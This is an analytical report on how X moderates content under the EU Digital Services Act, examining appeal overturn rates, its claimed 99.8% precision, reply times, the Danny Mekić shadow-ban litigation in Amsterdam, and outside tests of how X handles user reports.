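A platform can lower its overturn rate by rejecting more appeals, so a low rate is not necessarily a good sign. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, called the rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". In the second half of 2025 it was 10% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and 94% at the online shop SHEIN. Differences in the kinds of decision users dispute probably explain much of that range.

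X's 25% reversal rate for suspensions is also hard to reconcile with its more detailed figures. Almost all suspensions are for spam or child sexual exploitation. X reversed 16% of appeals against automated spam suspensions in English, 10% in French and 11% in German, and appeals over child sexual exploitation almost never succeeded. The overall rate should therefore be well below 25%. One table may include appeals against older suspensions that the other leaves out. X's figures on illegal content are similarly inconsistent, since it reported receiving one complaint in Croatia and reversing nine decisions there.

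In 2025, EU users filed 4,351 appeals against enforcement of X's policy on violent and hateful entities, and X granted 450 of them, or 10%. X did not separate automated decisions from human ones. It also did not give the number of penalties, so it is unknown what share of them users appealed.

### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

Users appealed 3.1% of the labels that software applied to English posts for hateful conduct, and X reversed the label in 57% of those appeals. Out of every 10,000 such labels, users appealed about 310 and X reversed about 176, or 1.8%.

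If X decided every appeal correctly, the true error rate is probably between 1.8% and 57%. It would be 1.8% if all 9,690 labels that users did not appeal were correct, and 57% if those labels were wrong as often as the appealed ones. X's software applied 271,531 of these labels in the EU in six months. At the English rates, between about 4,800 and 154,000 of them would have been wrong.

The true error rate is probably well below 57%, since users who know they broke the rule have little reason to appeal. But some users who were wrongly labeled don't appeal either, because a label leaves the post up and is easy to ignore. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy compared the problem to crimes that victims don't report to the police, which are missing from official statistics. People also differ in how readily they appeal, so the decisions that go unappealed may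 differ from the ones X reviews.

X can also decide appeals wrongly. Its median response time for label appeals was between about 6 and 18 minutes in every EU country, which leaves little time for a hard case. Some of its appeal rates exceed 100%, which is impossible if each penalty is counted once. One language has a rate of 1,305% for suspensions over intellectual property. Users may have appealed several times or appealed suspensions from an earlier period.

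A random audit would narrow the range considerably. Suppose X randomly picked 400 of the 9,690 labels that nobody appealed and had trained reviewers check them without knowing what the software had decided. If they found 40 mistakes, the error rate for unappealed labels would be about 10%, give or take three percentage points. Adding the 176 reversed labels would put the overall rate at about 11%, and very likely between 9% and 14%. X already has trained reviewers check a test sample item by item before it launches an automation, so it could use the same method to audit live labels.

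In 2019 a group of independent experts commissioned by Facebook told the company to publish precision and recall. Davy noted that they also wanted it to publish reversal rates, but not as the "sole public metric of accuracy".

A rise in reversals can still be a sign that mistakes have increased. According to Davy, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had evidently penalised more harmless posts, but the appeals could not show how many.

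### Is the software worse in some languages?

Multiplying the appeal rate by the overturn rate gives the share of all labels that X reversed. This share is better for comparing languages than the overturn rate alone, but it still excludes wrong labels that nobody appealed. The table covers labels for hateful conduct.

| Language | Automated labels appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of automated labels reversed | Share of human labels reversed |
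|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 6.3% | 62% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| German | 6.0% | 61% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| French | 4.3% | 69% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| English | 3.1% | 57% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Spanish | 3.3% | 54% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Portuguese | 3.2% | 54% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Polish | 2.6% | 49% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The table does not show automation to be consistently less accurate in languages with fewer moderators. Dutch has the highest share of reversed labels, and X listed no moderator who spoke it. But German is almost as high, and X had more moderators with German as their primary language than with any other EU language except English. Polish has the lowest share, although only one moderator spoke it, as a secondary language. Spanish and Portuguese, which had just lost many of their moderators, have lower shares than French and German, which had gained some.

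The appeals are only weak evidence against the idea that the software is worse where X has fewer moderators. Germans may appeal more readily than Poles, and X may have rejected good appeals in Polish because so few of its moderators could read the posts.

Rates for smaller languages are very unreliable because they may be based on only a few cases. The rates for automated labels in Irish could come from as few as 13 labels, two appeals and one reversal. In Danish, X reversed 71% of appeals, which could be five out of seven. If so, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

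### Does software make more mistakes than people?

Overturn rates suggest that X's automated hateful-conduct labels are wrong more often than those applied by humans. X published both rates for 17 languages, and the automated rate was higher in 16 of them. The exception was Romanian, where the human rate may be based on only three appeals. The comparison is less clear for other rules.

| Share of appeals that succeeded | English | French | German |
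|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct labels, software | 57% | 69% | 61% |
| Hateful conduct labels, people | 45% | 53% | 45% |
| Abuse and harassment labels, people | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| Violent speech labels, people | 25% | 26% | 32% |
| Violent speech removals, software | 23% | 28% | 21% |
| Violent speech removals, people | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Spam suspensions, software | 16% | 10% | 11% |
| Spam suspensions, people | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

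The strongest evidence in X's figures that its software makes more mistakes than its moderators comes from removals of English-language content for violent speech. X reversed the automated removals more than twice as often as the human ones. Users appealed against 4.8% of the automated removals and 4.7% of the human ones, so a difference in their willingness to appeal is unlikely to explain the gap.

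Even here, software and people judged different posts. Software searched everything on X for violent speech, while people mostly judged posts that users had reported. Because violations are more common among reported posts, a moderator who recognised threats no better than the software would still make fewer wrong removals. The staff who decide appeals may also be more willing to overrule a program than a colleague.

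The highest rates in the table belong to people. When users appealed against labels for abuse and harassment, all of which moderators had applied, X reversed 72% of them in English and 90% in German. For posts that moderators removed under the same rule, the English rate was only 8%. X may remove clear cases of abuse and label the doubtful ones, which would make the labels easier to contest. Whatever the reason, the type of case can matter more than whether a person or a program decides it. (The French and German rates for human labels on abuse and violent speech may each rest on only about 20 to 50 appeals.)

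The overturn rate can be misleading, as it is for spam. In English, appeals against automated spam suspensions succeeded 16 times as often as appeals against human ones. But users appealed against only 0.3% of the automated suspensions, compared with 2.9% of the human ones, presumably because most of the suspended accounts were bots. X reversed about 5 in 10,000 of all the automated suspensions and 3 in 10,000 of all the human ones, which is less than a twofold difference. Even a rate of 5 in 10,000 would mean about 40,000 wrongly suspended accounts if it applied to all of X's automated spam suspensions in the EU in those six months.

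X would have to give the same posts to its software and its moderators, then compare both sets of decisions with those of a more careful panel, to settle the question. The results would probably differ by rule, and those differences matter more than an overall average for deciding what to automate.

### The 99.8% precision that X reported in 2026

For the second half of 2025, the EU's common format required platforms to report the precision, recall and accuracy of their automated systems, in addition to data on appeals. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave a post alone. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the results, and the last column below is calculated from their figures.

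| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |

X had the highest precision of the eight platforms in the study, with only two in every 1,000 flags wrong. Yet in 2024, X reversed about 18 in every 1,000 automated hateful-conduct labels in English, a figure that includes only the mistakes users appealed.

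The software may have improved in the meantime, but spam could also explain the difference. In the six months of 2024, X took about 81 million actions in the EU and reversed about 71,000, or 0.09%. X could have reported a precision above 99.9% by counting every decision it did not reverse as correct, but almost all of those decisions were about spam. Even if such an overall figure is true, readers can learn very little from it about X's accuracy on hateful posts.

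Trujillo and colleagues do not report how X measured its figures. The three numbers do, however, reveal something about the test, provided they all come from the same one. Suppose X tested the software on 10,000 posts:

1. An accuracy of 98.84% means the software made 116 mistakes.
2. A recall of 98.65% means it missed 1.35% of the violations.
3. A precision of 99.80% means its wrong flags were equal to about 0.2% of the number of violations.
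4. Together, the mistakes were equal to about 1.55% of the number of violations. If that is 116 mistakes, the test contained about 7,500 violations.

About three quarters of the posts in the test must therefore have broken the rules, which is far too many for a random sample of posts on X. The company probably used posts that its software had flagged or its moderators had reviewed. If so, the 98.65% recall leaves out violations that nobody had noticed, which a measure of recall should include.

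The software's precision would also be lower on ordinary posts. In the test, it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the harmless posts. With the same error rates on a million posts of which 1% break the rules, it would catch 9,865 violations and wrongly flag about 5,900 harmless posts, for a precision of about 63%. The actual precision may be higher, because harmless posts that reach a moderator are often harder to judge than ordinary ones. But the 99.8% figure depends heavily on which posts X tested.

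Facebook's figures suggest that it tested on something closer to a random sample, with at most 1% violations. That seems to be a harder test than X's, so Facebook's much lower recall (52%, against X's 98.65%) may not mean that its system is worse. X's figure is easier to compare with TikTok's, which also seems to come from a set made up mostly of violations. X did better than TikTok on all three measures, though TikTok's posts may have been harder to judge.

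Accuracy is a poor measure when most posts are harmless. If 99% of posts are harmless, a program that flags nothing is right 99% of the time. In YouTube's row, accuracy was slightly higher than X's, although recall was close to zero. Before the first reports came out, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) found in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that even a simple classifier could reach 95% accuracy for this reason. They argued that regulators should interpret "accuracy" in the law as precision and recall.

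Other platforms' figures also change with the method. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but gave 91.8% in the common format for the next six months. Facebook reported a precision of 96% in the EU, and Instagram reported 97%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which cover half of the same period, give worldwide figures of "more than 90%" for Facebook and "more than 87%" for Instagram.

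Meta's worldwide figures are more informative than X's because Meta stated that they measure the share of all removals that were correct. It acknowledged that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Averages can also hide short failures, such as a bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's wrong removals late that year, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

X compiled its own figures for the second half of 2025. Maynard's *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* says the DSA does not require an outside auditor to verify the data in these reports. X's annual audit, described in the accounting firm BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), did assess X's duty to publish them, but the audit period ended on 30 June 2025, the day before the start of the period for which X reported 99.8%.

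### How X could measure what its software misses

Relying on appeals can make a worse system look better, because nobody appeals when software misses a violation. If X raised its decision threshold, the software would wrongly flag fewer posts but miss more violations. Appeals and reversals would fall, so the software would score better on X's 2024 measure.

Reviewers can measure recall by reading a random sample of the posts that the software left alone, but this is slow because so few of those posts break a rule. Wei and colleagues tested a faster method called stratified sampling. A classifier first sorts posts into groups by how likely they are to break a rule. Reviewers then read more posts from the groups where violations are likely, and the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

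In the worked example at the start of this report, the software missed 2,000 violations at the middle threshold. Suppose 1,500 of them are among the 20,000 highest-scoring posts that it left alone. A sample of 1,000 posts from that group would contain about 75 violations, compared with about two in a sample of 1,000 from all the posts it left alone. Reviewers would still need to sample the low-scoring posts, since the classifier may give low scores to some kinds of abuse. X already has the classifiers and the scores, so it would mainly need reviewers' time.

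## What can a user do after a mistaken suspension or restriction?

X reversed about 71,000 decisions on appeal in the EU between April and September 2024, so appeals work for some users. But users can appeal only if they know about the penalty. Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate, found out about his penalty in October 2023, when other users told him they couldn't find his account. He went to court to learn what X's software had done, and the litigation lasted two and a half years.

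### From the notice to the reply

In the EU, the DSA sets out what should happen after software suspends an account by mistake:

1. X sends the user a statement of reasons, at the latest when the suspension takes effect. It must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law that X applied, any use of automation, and the ways to contest the decision.
2. The user appeals through X's own system, which must be free and stay open for at least six months after the decision.
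3. X reviews the case.
4. X replies with its reasons and tells the user what other routes are available.
5. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. The user can also go to court, with or without appealing to X first.

In its October 2024 report, X said that human moderators handle complaints as well as initial decisions. If a dispute is about illegal content, they check the post against X's rules and then against local law. They can ask for a second or third opinion, and the hardest cases go to specialists and then to X's lawyers.

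The DSA lets software alone impose the original penalty, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on appeals, which platforms may not make by automated means alone. Software imposed 99.8% of X's EU suspensions in that period, so an appeal is usually a user's first chance to have a person look at the case. However, "supervise" is a loose word, and a moderator who approves a hundred suggested answers an hour might satisfy the rule without catching many mistakes.

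### Replies after six minutes or two weeks

X publishes its median reply time to appeals for each EU country. Half of the users who appealed had an answer within that time. These are the figures for April to September 2024.

| Type of appeal | Fastest country (hours) | Slowest country (hours) | Countries under one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspensions | 0.1 | 3.7 | 26 of 27 |
| Restricted-reach labels | 0.1 | 0.3 | 27 of 27 |
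| Sensitive media actions | Under 0.1 | 37.6 | 17 of 27 |
| Actions on posts | 0.6 | 357.7 | 1 of 27 |
| Restrictions on live features | 8.4 | 398.1 | 0 of 26 |

In Germany, X's median time to answer an appeal against a suspension was about six minutes. That speed suggests that software may have been answering, and if it was doing so alone, X was breaking the law. X was not automatically rejecting every appeal, because it reversed its decision in 30% of the German appeals.

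Human moderators could have reviewed X's suspension appeals. X received about 1,300 a day from the EU. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 108 hours a day, or 14 people working eight-hour shifts. If users in the rest of the world appealed at the same rate, X would need a little over a hundred people on shift, and it had 1,275 moderators.

Starting on each case almost as soon as it arrives is harder. It helps that X's teams, according to the company, work around the clock, but appeals come in bursts and some need a reviewer who knows a particular language. Software may therefore sort the appeals, suggest answers or settle the easy ones. X does not publish the share of appeals that a person decided or how long reviewers spent on each, so its speed alone doesn't show whether it followed the rule.

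Appeals about posts took much longer in some countries, with a median of over 300 hours in Finland, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Slovakia. By then most of a post's potential audience has moved on, so winning the appeal may do little for its author.

All six of those medians are between 341 and 358 hours, just over two weeks, while 18 other countries had medians below 13 hours. This suggests that X answered some appeals within hours and left others until a deadline or a batch process at around 14 days, although X does not explain the pattern. If so, a fairly small difference in the share of appeals that waited two weeks could explain why France's median was 4.6 hours and Italy's was 349. For example, raising that share from 45% to 55% would move the median from a few hours to two weeks.

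A shortage of moderators who know the local language may be part of the cause. X listed almost no moderators who spoke the main languages of the six slow countries. But it also listed none who spoke Danish, Romanian or Slovenian, and the medians in Denmark, Romania and Slovenia were under five hours. Germany's median was 187 hours, even though X had many German-speaking moderators.

X reversed about 6% of the contested decisions on posts in the six countries with longer waits, compared with about 10% elsewhere.

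### The restriction on Danny Mekić's account

On 11 October 2023 Mekić posted in Dutch that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would soon be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals. He linked to a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS on criticism of an EU plan to combat child sexual abuse. His post contained the word *kinderporno* (child pornography). X's software flagged the post and restricted his whole account the same day.

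X stopped suggesting Danny Mekić's account when other users tried to mention it, left his posts out of search results and stopped showing them to people who did not follow him. Users call this a shadow ban because the platform does not tell the person affected. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025), the restrictions began after he posted about his own newspaper article on the plan. X later identified the earlier post as the cause.

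| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2023 | Software restricts the account |
| 13 October | Other users tell Mekić they can't find him, and he emails X and requests his data |
| 15 October | He writes again and gets a standard reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases" |
| 16 October | After a further review X decides the restriction was wrong and lifts it, without telling him |
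| 14 November | X answers his data request by pointing to its privacy policy |
| 12 January 2024 | X's lawyer names the post that set off the restriction |

To its credit, X corrected the mistake within five days. It is unclear whether his emails prompted the review. He learned the cause three months later, after he had started two court cases.

The ordinary appeal process did not help Mekić. He told the court that X's automated form had shown no restriction on his account. A second form gave an error message when he tried to object to a shadow ban. He found X's email address only on an English-language page that he could not reach from the Dutch site. Ten months earlier, Musk had said that Twitter would start telling users about shadow bans and let them appeal, according to Platformer's *How Elon botched his war on bots*.

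#### The data-protection judgment

Two judges of the Amsterdam District Court ruled on his claims, a day apart. The judgment of 4 July 2024 (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that gives people a right to see the data a company holds on them. It also entitles them to an explanation if software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

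X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the system's parameters. The judge rejected this because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić. Human involvement would require a review by someone who had the authority to change the decision and considered all the relevant data. A moderator who simply confirms a software recommendation would probably fail that test, although the test comes from a different law than the rule on appeals.

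The judge also found the effect significant. Mekić used the account for his work, and the restriction made him harder to find. It also linked him to child abuse, which could have led to a report to NCMEC and perhaps to trouble entering the United States. X denied reporting him, and the judge found too little evidence that it had.

The judge faulted X for not telling Mekić about the restriction at once, because that would have let him object, but did not fault it for restricting the account while it investigated. The judge gave X one month to hand over his data and explain the decision, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day it was late. The data had to include "reputation scores", labels and the contents of Guano, an internal log of every action X has taken on an account. X denied using reputation scores or labels, but the judge doubted this because of screenshots Mekić submitted. The code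 X published in August 2026 refers to such a score, which exempts some accounts from a spam check.

#### The small-claims judgment

The Court of Amsterdam (2024, English translation) decided the case on 5 July under a European procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. X objected that the case was too complex and that a ruling could cost it far more than €5,000 in other disputes. The judge replied that only the value of Mekić's own claim counted, because otherwise almost any small claim against a large company would be too big for the procedure.

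This judge was stricter than the first about the restriction itself. Fighting child abuse material would justify an intervention, but the post contained none, and the judge did not accept the automated flag as an excuse. X also relied on terms that let it stop all or part of a paid service at any time and for any reason. The judge held these terms unfair under EU consumer law and declared that X had broken its contract. Mekić received $1.87 in damages, equal to six days of the $9.68 he paid each month for his account.

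X had two main defences under the DSA. It argued that the duty to give reasons covers restrictions on particular posts, and that X had restricted an account instead. The judge answered that hiding a whole account also hides each of its posts. X also pointed to the huge number of posts on its platform, but the judge noted that the DSA places extra duties on large platforms because they are large.

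None of X's messages to Mekić met the requirements, so X had breached Article 17 of the DSA, the duty to give reasons. Yet the judge refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully, because by then Mekić knew the reasons and had not claimed any harm from the missing notice. The judge ordered X to give him a proper contact point within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. Under Article 12, such a contact point cannot rely solely on automated tools.

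Some accounts of the case make the result sound broader than it was. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, wrote that the court had declared violations of Articles 12 and 17, but the only formal declaration was about the contract. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, called it the first damages award under the DSA that he knew of, but the judge awarded the $1.87 for breach of contract. Leerssen also described the case as the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17, which matters more for other users.

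#### X's appeal

In August 2024, X offered Mekić some of the data if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. X then asked the district court to cancel or reduce the daily penalties, arguing that it had done all it could. In a ruling published in March 2025, the court found that X could have complied but chose to provide only limited information, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. At €4,000 a day, the penalties could have reached about €770,000 by then, though Mekić had told X he would not collect them for the time being.

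X also appealed against the data-protection judgment. It had released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, saying the full text would reveal trade secrets about moderation, spam filters and advertising. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the uncensored notes and ruled on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court went through them section by section and mostly rejected X's defence. X had warned in general terms that people could use the information to get around its systems, but it could not explain how showing these specific labels to this user would help anyone do that. In their expert opinion on the dispute, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos also saw only limited risks of circumvention.

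X won on two points. It could leave out employees' names and give the day of each automated action without the exact time. The judges accepted that precise times would show how quickly X's systems respond, which could help people who run bots.

The ruling took effect immediately, but Mekić has to enforce it himself, as Claudia van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice and security, told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*. She regarded the decision as an application of existing law to one case. In March 2025, the Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, had refused Mekić's request to act against X. Van Bruggen wrote that ACM may consider an ongoing civil case when it sets its priorities, so suing may make the regulator less likely to step in.

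#### A penalty missing from X's figures

The case also shows a gap in the figures on how much of its enforcement X automates. X's EU tables for 2024 count labels on posts, removals and suspensions, but have no row for temporary restrictions on whole accounts. The table of labels also does not list child sexual exploitation among its policies. Unless X had stopped using this penalty by April 2024, its totals leave out a kind of automated enforcement that a court has examined in detail.

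X's usual monitoring relies on complaints, so it would also miss mistakes that users don't know about. The Under the Hood tool might have alerted Mekić if it had existed then, though some time after the event.

In the data-protection case, the judge said the software selected posts by certain words. That sounds like a keyword heuristic, which would flag a news headline about child abuse as readily as an offer to sell abuse material. But X told Mekić that it had safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers. Yaccarino told the Senate that X had limited a text model to certain languages and users after false positives, and she and X may have been describing the same system. The safeguards did not protect Mekić, a PhD candidate who wrote for a national newspaper.

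### Do out-of-court bodies hear disputes with X?

The small-claims case cost Mekić little because he represented himself and the judge ordered X to pay his costs of €162.43. But he is a legal researcher, and most people would not sue over $1.87.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) created out-of-court bodies to hear disputes between users and platforms over suspensions and restrictions. National regulators certify the bodies, which must be independent of the platforms and charge users nothing or a nominal fee. A body normally has 90 days to decide. If it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees. Platforms must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them, so X could lose a dispute and keep the account suspended.

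X reported no out-of-court disputes between August 2024 and June 2025. This is strange, because it rejected more than 200,000 appeals from EU users in six months of 2024. Most of those users were probably spammers or had other reasons to let the matter drop, and some may not have known that certified dispute bodies existed. Others may have filed disputes that X did not answer or did not count. Each body must report the disputes it receives to its regulator every year, so comparing those reports with X's figure would show whether users filed no disputes or X did not answer or count them.

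### Mistakes that affect thousands of users at once

An appeal process is better suited to isolated mistakes than to mass ones. On 11 December 2022, Twitter cut off hundreds of thousands of accounts within hours, and most of their owners had no way to appeal.

Musk had tweeted that "the bots are in for a surprise tomorrow". Twitter's staff identified mobile networks that large groups of spam accounts were using. According to Platformer, they first stopped sending text messages to users on those networks, including the codes some people needed to log in. Then they blocked all traffic from about 30 carriers, mainly in the Asia-Pacific region. For 70 minutes, Twitter was unavailable through the main telecom providers in India and Russia and the second-largest in Indonesia.

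Complaints arrived almost at once. When an engineer shared an email from one carrier, a colleague replied on the company's internal chat that he would expect more because they had blocked some huge carriers. Twitter soon lifted the block and told the carriers that "routing configuration changes" had caused the problem. Platformer's account is based on internal messages that contradict that explanation.

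These users were blocked because people had chosen a rule so broad that it treated every customer of a phone company as a suspected spammer, not because a classifier had misjudged them or the software had broken down. The block may have had high recall for spam on those networks, but its precision must have been very low. Testing the rule on a sample of accounts first would have revealed the problem.

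Twitter had a real software fault that same weekend, but it may have let a violation through rather than penalising anybody. Musk asked why the company's systems had not caught a cryptocurrency scam by an account impersonating him. One employee thought the account had escaped because Twitter had verified it under the old system, before somebody hacked it. Another said that Smyte, one of the tools for spotting unusual behaviour, had been unstable for at least a week.

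The text model that X restricted after its false positives is a clearer example of a bad classifier.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a classifier wrongly flags a post, a reviewer can look at it and restore the account. A network block leaves no post to review, and the user may be unable to open the appeal form. Only the company can lift the block, which it does for everyone at once. Twitter quickly lifted one such block in December 2022, apparently because carriers and users complained through other channels. Platformer blamed the block partly on the shrinking number of engineers and on large changes made without checking the consequences.

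### Users outside the EU

Most of the people Twitter cut off that Sunday lived outside the EU, so the DSA would not have helped them even if its obligations had already applied to Twitter. Users outside the EU can appeal through X's own system, and the moderators who read EU users' appeals may well read theirs too, since X says its teams work on cases from across the world. But the DSA does not entitle them to a statement of reasons, a decision supervised by qualified staff or review by an out-of-court body. X's published reply times do not cover them either.

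Users outside the EU may also have less protection under their contracts. The Dutch judge struck down terms that let X withdraw a paid service at any time and for any reason, because they were unfair under an EU directive on consumer contracts. In the United States, courts have usually dismissed lawsuits by suspended users, often under Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for many of their moderation decisions.

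The right to see one's own data extends somewhat further. Britain kept the GDPR's rules on access after leaving the EU, so a user there could make much the same request as Mekić. A user in India or Indonesia would have to rely on local law and could cite the Amsterdam judgments only as an example.

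## What happens when users report posts that break the rules?

Danny Mekić lost most of his audience because X's software flagged a harmless post. The software can also miss a post that breaks the rules, and then X depends on users to report it. Outside groups have tested how X responds to these reports. They find posts they believe break the rules, report them through X's ordinary tools, and count how many are still up a few days later.

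### Three tests in 2023

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and misinformation, ran three of these tests in 2023.

| Published | Posts that CCDH reported | Wait | Still up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 hateful tweets by paying subscribers | 4 days | 99% |
| September | 300 hateful posts from 100 accounts | 7 days | 86% |
| November | 200 hateful posts linked to the Israel–Hamas war | 7 days | 98% |

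For the June test, researchers collected tweets posted within the previous month by subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid version of the service. Twitter removed one of them and left its author's account active, according to Axios' *Twitter not removing hateful posts from subscribed users, study finds* (2023). The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Twitter fails to act on 99% of Twitter Blue accounts tweeting hate* presents this as a sign that Twitter was letting subscribers break its rules without consequences. But the test included no tweets by non-paying users, so it can't show that subscribers got special treatment.

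In September, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023) found that X had left up 259 of the 300 reported posts. The Hindu noted that 90 of the 100 accounts were also still active a week after the reports. For the November test, the Center's *Israel-Gaza crisis* (2023) gives the wait between reporting posts and checking them as seven days, but Jones (2023), writing in Fortune, gave it as two weeks and may have counted up to the day of publication.

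The results are too lopsided for the small samples to matter much. A bigger limitation is that CCDH could only report posts that X's software had not already removed. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the software quickly removes 700 of them. If CCDH reports the other 300 and X removes 42 (14%), CCDH can truthfully say that X left up 86% of the posts it reported, even though X removed 742 of the original 1,000. The tests are therefore evidence of how X responds to user reports, but not of how much hate it catches overall.

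These findings also don't show that X became worse at handling reports after it cut its staff. In August 2021, more than a year before the sale, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that Twitter had left up 89% of the antisemitic posts reported to it. That is close to the 86% of reported posts left up in September 2023, when 140 of the 300 posts were antisemitic. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but the 2021 result doesn't suggest that reporting hateful tweets worked well before the cuts.

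#### Who decides that a post breaks the rules?

CCDH both chose the posts and judged them, calling each of the 300 in the September test a "clear violation" of X's hate speech policies. Some were easy cases, such as swastikas and racist caricatures, but a campaigning group may read the rules more strictly than X does. The test would have been better if reviewers who did not know X's decisions had applied the written rules, and if CCDH had reported some harmless posts too, to show whether X was telling good reports from bad ones or ignoring nearly all of them.

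Later events give some support to the judgement of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) that the 300 posts it reported broke X's rules. In the week after the reports, 41 of the posts disappeared. Within days of CCDH publishing its results, another 161 had gone, leaving 98 still up, according to its *After Facing Public Blowback, X Continues Content Moderation Failure* (2023). Some users may have deleted their own posts, and X may have removed others just to end the bad publicity. But if X removed most of the 161 because they broke its rules, it had failed to act on correct reports.

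#### X's reply and its lawsuit

X accused CCDH of making "false claims" and of misrepresenting how widely users had viewed the posts, according to Axios' *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech* (2023). View counts matter to X's policy, introduced in April 2023, of leaving most violations up and limiting their reach, although they don't affect whether a post breaks the rules. If X labelled a hateful post and hid it from most readers, the post would still count as one that X "continued to host". X could answer this part of the criticism by publishing how many of the 259 posts it had labelled.

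By then X was already suing CCDH. UPI (2023) reported that Musk sent CCDH a letter on 20 July 2023 threatening legal action over "troubling and baseless claims" that seemed meant to harm Twitter's advertising business. X then sued, accusing CCDH of making false claims and scaring off advertisers, according to Silicon UK's *Watchdog Alleges X/Twitter Failing To Tackle Online Hate*. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed. X had not sued for defamation, so the judge did not have to decide whether CCDH's figures were right.

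### The same kind of image, reported in two ways

In an experiment published in 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan made 50 nude images with AI and posted them on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules forbid. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours. After more than three weeks, it had removed none of the others.

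The images were similar, so the difference almost certainly came from how the researchers reported them. American copyright law protects a platform from liability for its users' posts only if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. X had no equally strong legal reason to act on the nudity reports.

Fifty images are a small sample, and X may treat a report from a real victim differently. But the experiment shows that X could handle a report within a day when it had a strong reason to. The CCDH results may therefore reflect X's priorities as much as a shortage of moderators.

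### How often X acts on legal notices in the EU

In the EU, X also has a legal reason to act, because it can become liable for leaving a post up after a user sends it a notice that makes clear the post is illegal. X published the outcomes of these notices for April to September 2024. The table adds up its figures for four kinds of content and omits a handful of actions in smaller categories.

| Subject of the notice | Notices | Posts blocked under local law | Posts deleted worldwide | Share acted on |
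|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or harmful speech | 134,170 | 50,364 | 3,065 | 40% |
| Violence | 19,585 | 3,675 | 2,928 | 34% |
| Elections and civic discourse | 12,015 | 1,266 | 68 | 11% |
| Scams and fraud | 23,326 | 2,083 | 41 | 9% |

X also handled notices quickly. Its median time to handle a notice about illegal or harmful speech ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 hours, depending on the country. Notices about scams took longer, with medians of 8.9 hours in Germany and 14 hours in France.

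X acted on 40% of the speech notices, but on at most 14% of the posts in CCDH's tests. The difference may be due more to who reports, and how, than to any improvement at X. According to FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024), a user in the app must choose the option to report illegal content in the EU and then fill in a web form. The form asks for a detailed explanation, the exact location of the post and contact details. X's other reporting options don't require such a long form. People who complete it may have stronger cases, and they give the moderator more information.

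X also blocked far more posts than it deleted. A blocked post is hidden in the country whose law it breaks but stays visible elsewhere. X lists some notices under "EU" instead of a country, and may block those posts more widely. A tester outside the country could therefore count a post as still up after X had blocked it.

X's moderators apply its own rules before local law. Of the posts in the speech notices, they deleted 2% worldwide and blocked another 38% under local law. This suggests that X's rules allow a lot of speech that European countries prohibit. X may also have put restricted-reach labels on some of these posts, but its figures on notices don't include labels.

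How often X acted on user reports varied widely by country. X acted on 53% of the speech notices from Germany and 23% of those from France. It had almost as many French-speaking moderators as German-speaking ones, so a shortage of French speakers probably doesn't explain the gap. German law may prohibit more of what people report, or German users may send better notices. X listed no outcome for about 3,900 of the 25,044 French notices, but leaving those out raises the French share only to 27%.

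The 40% figure does not measure how accurate X's decisions were. If 60% of the notices concerned legal posts, X was right to reject that many, but if nearly all the posts were illegal, it wrongly left most of them up. Lawyers could estimate the share of illegal posts by reviewing a random sample of the notices.

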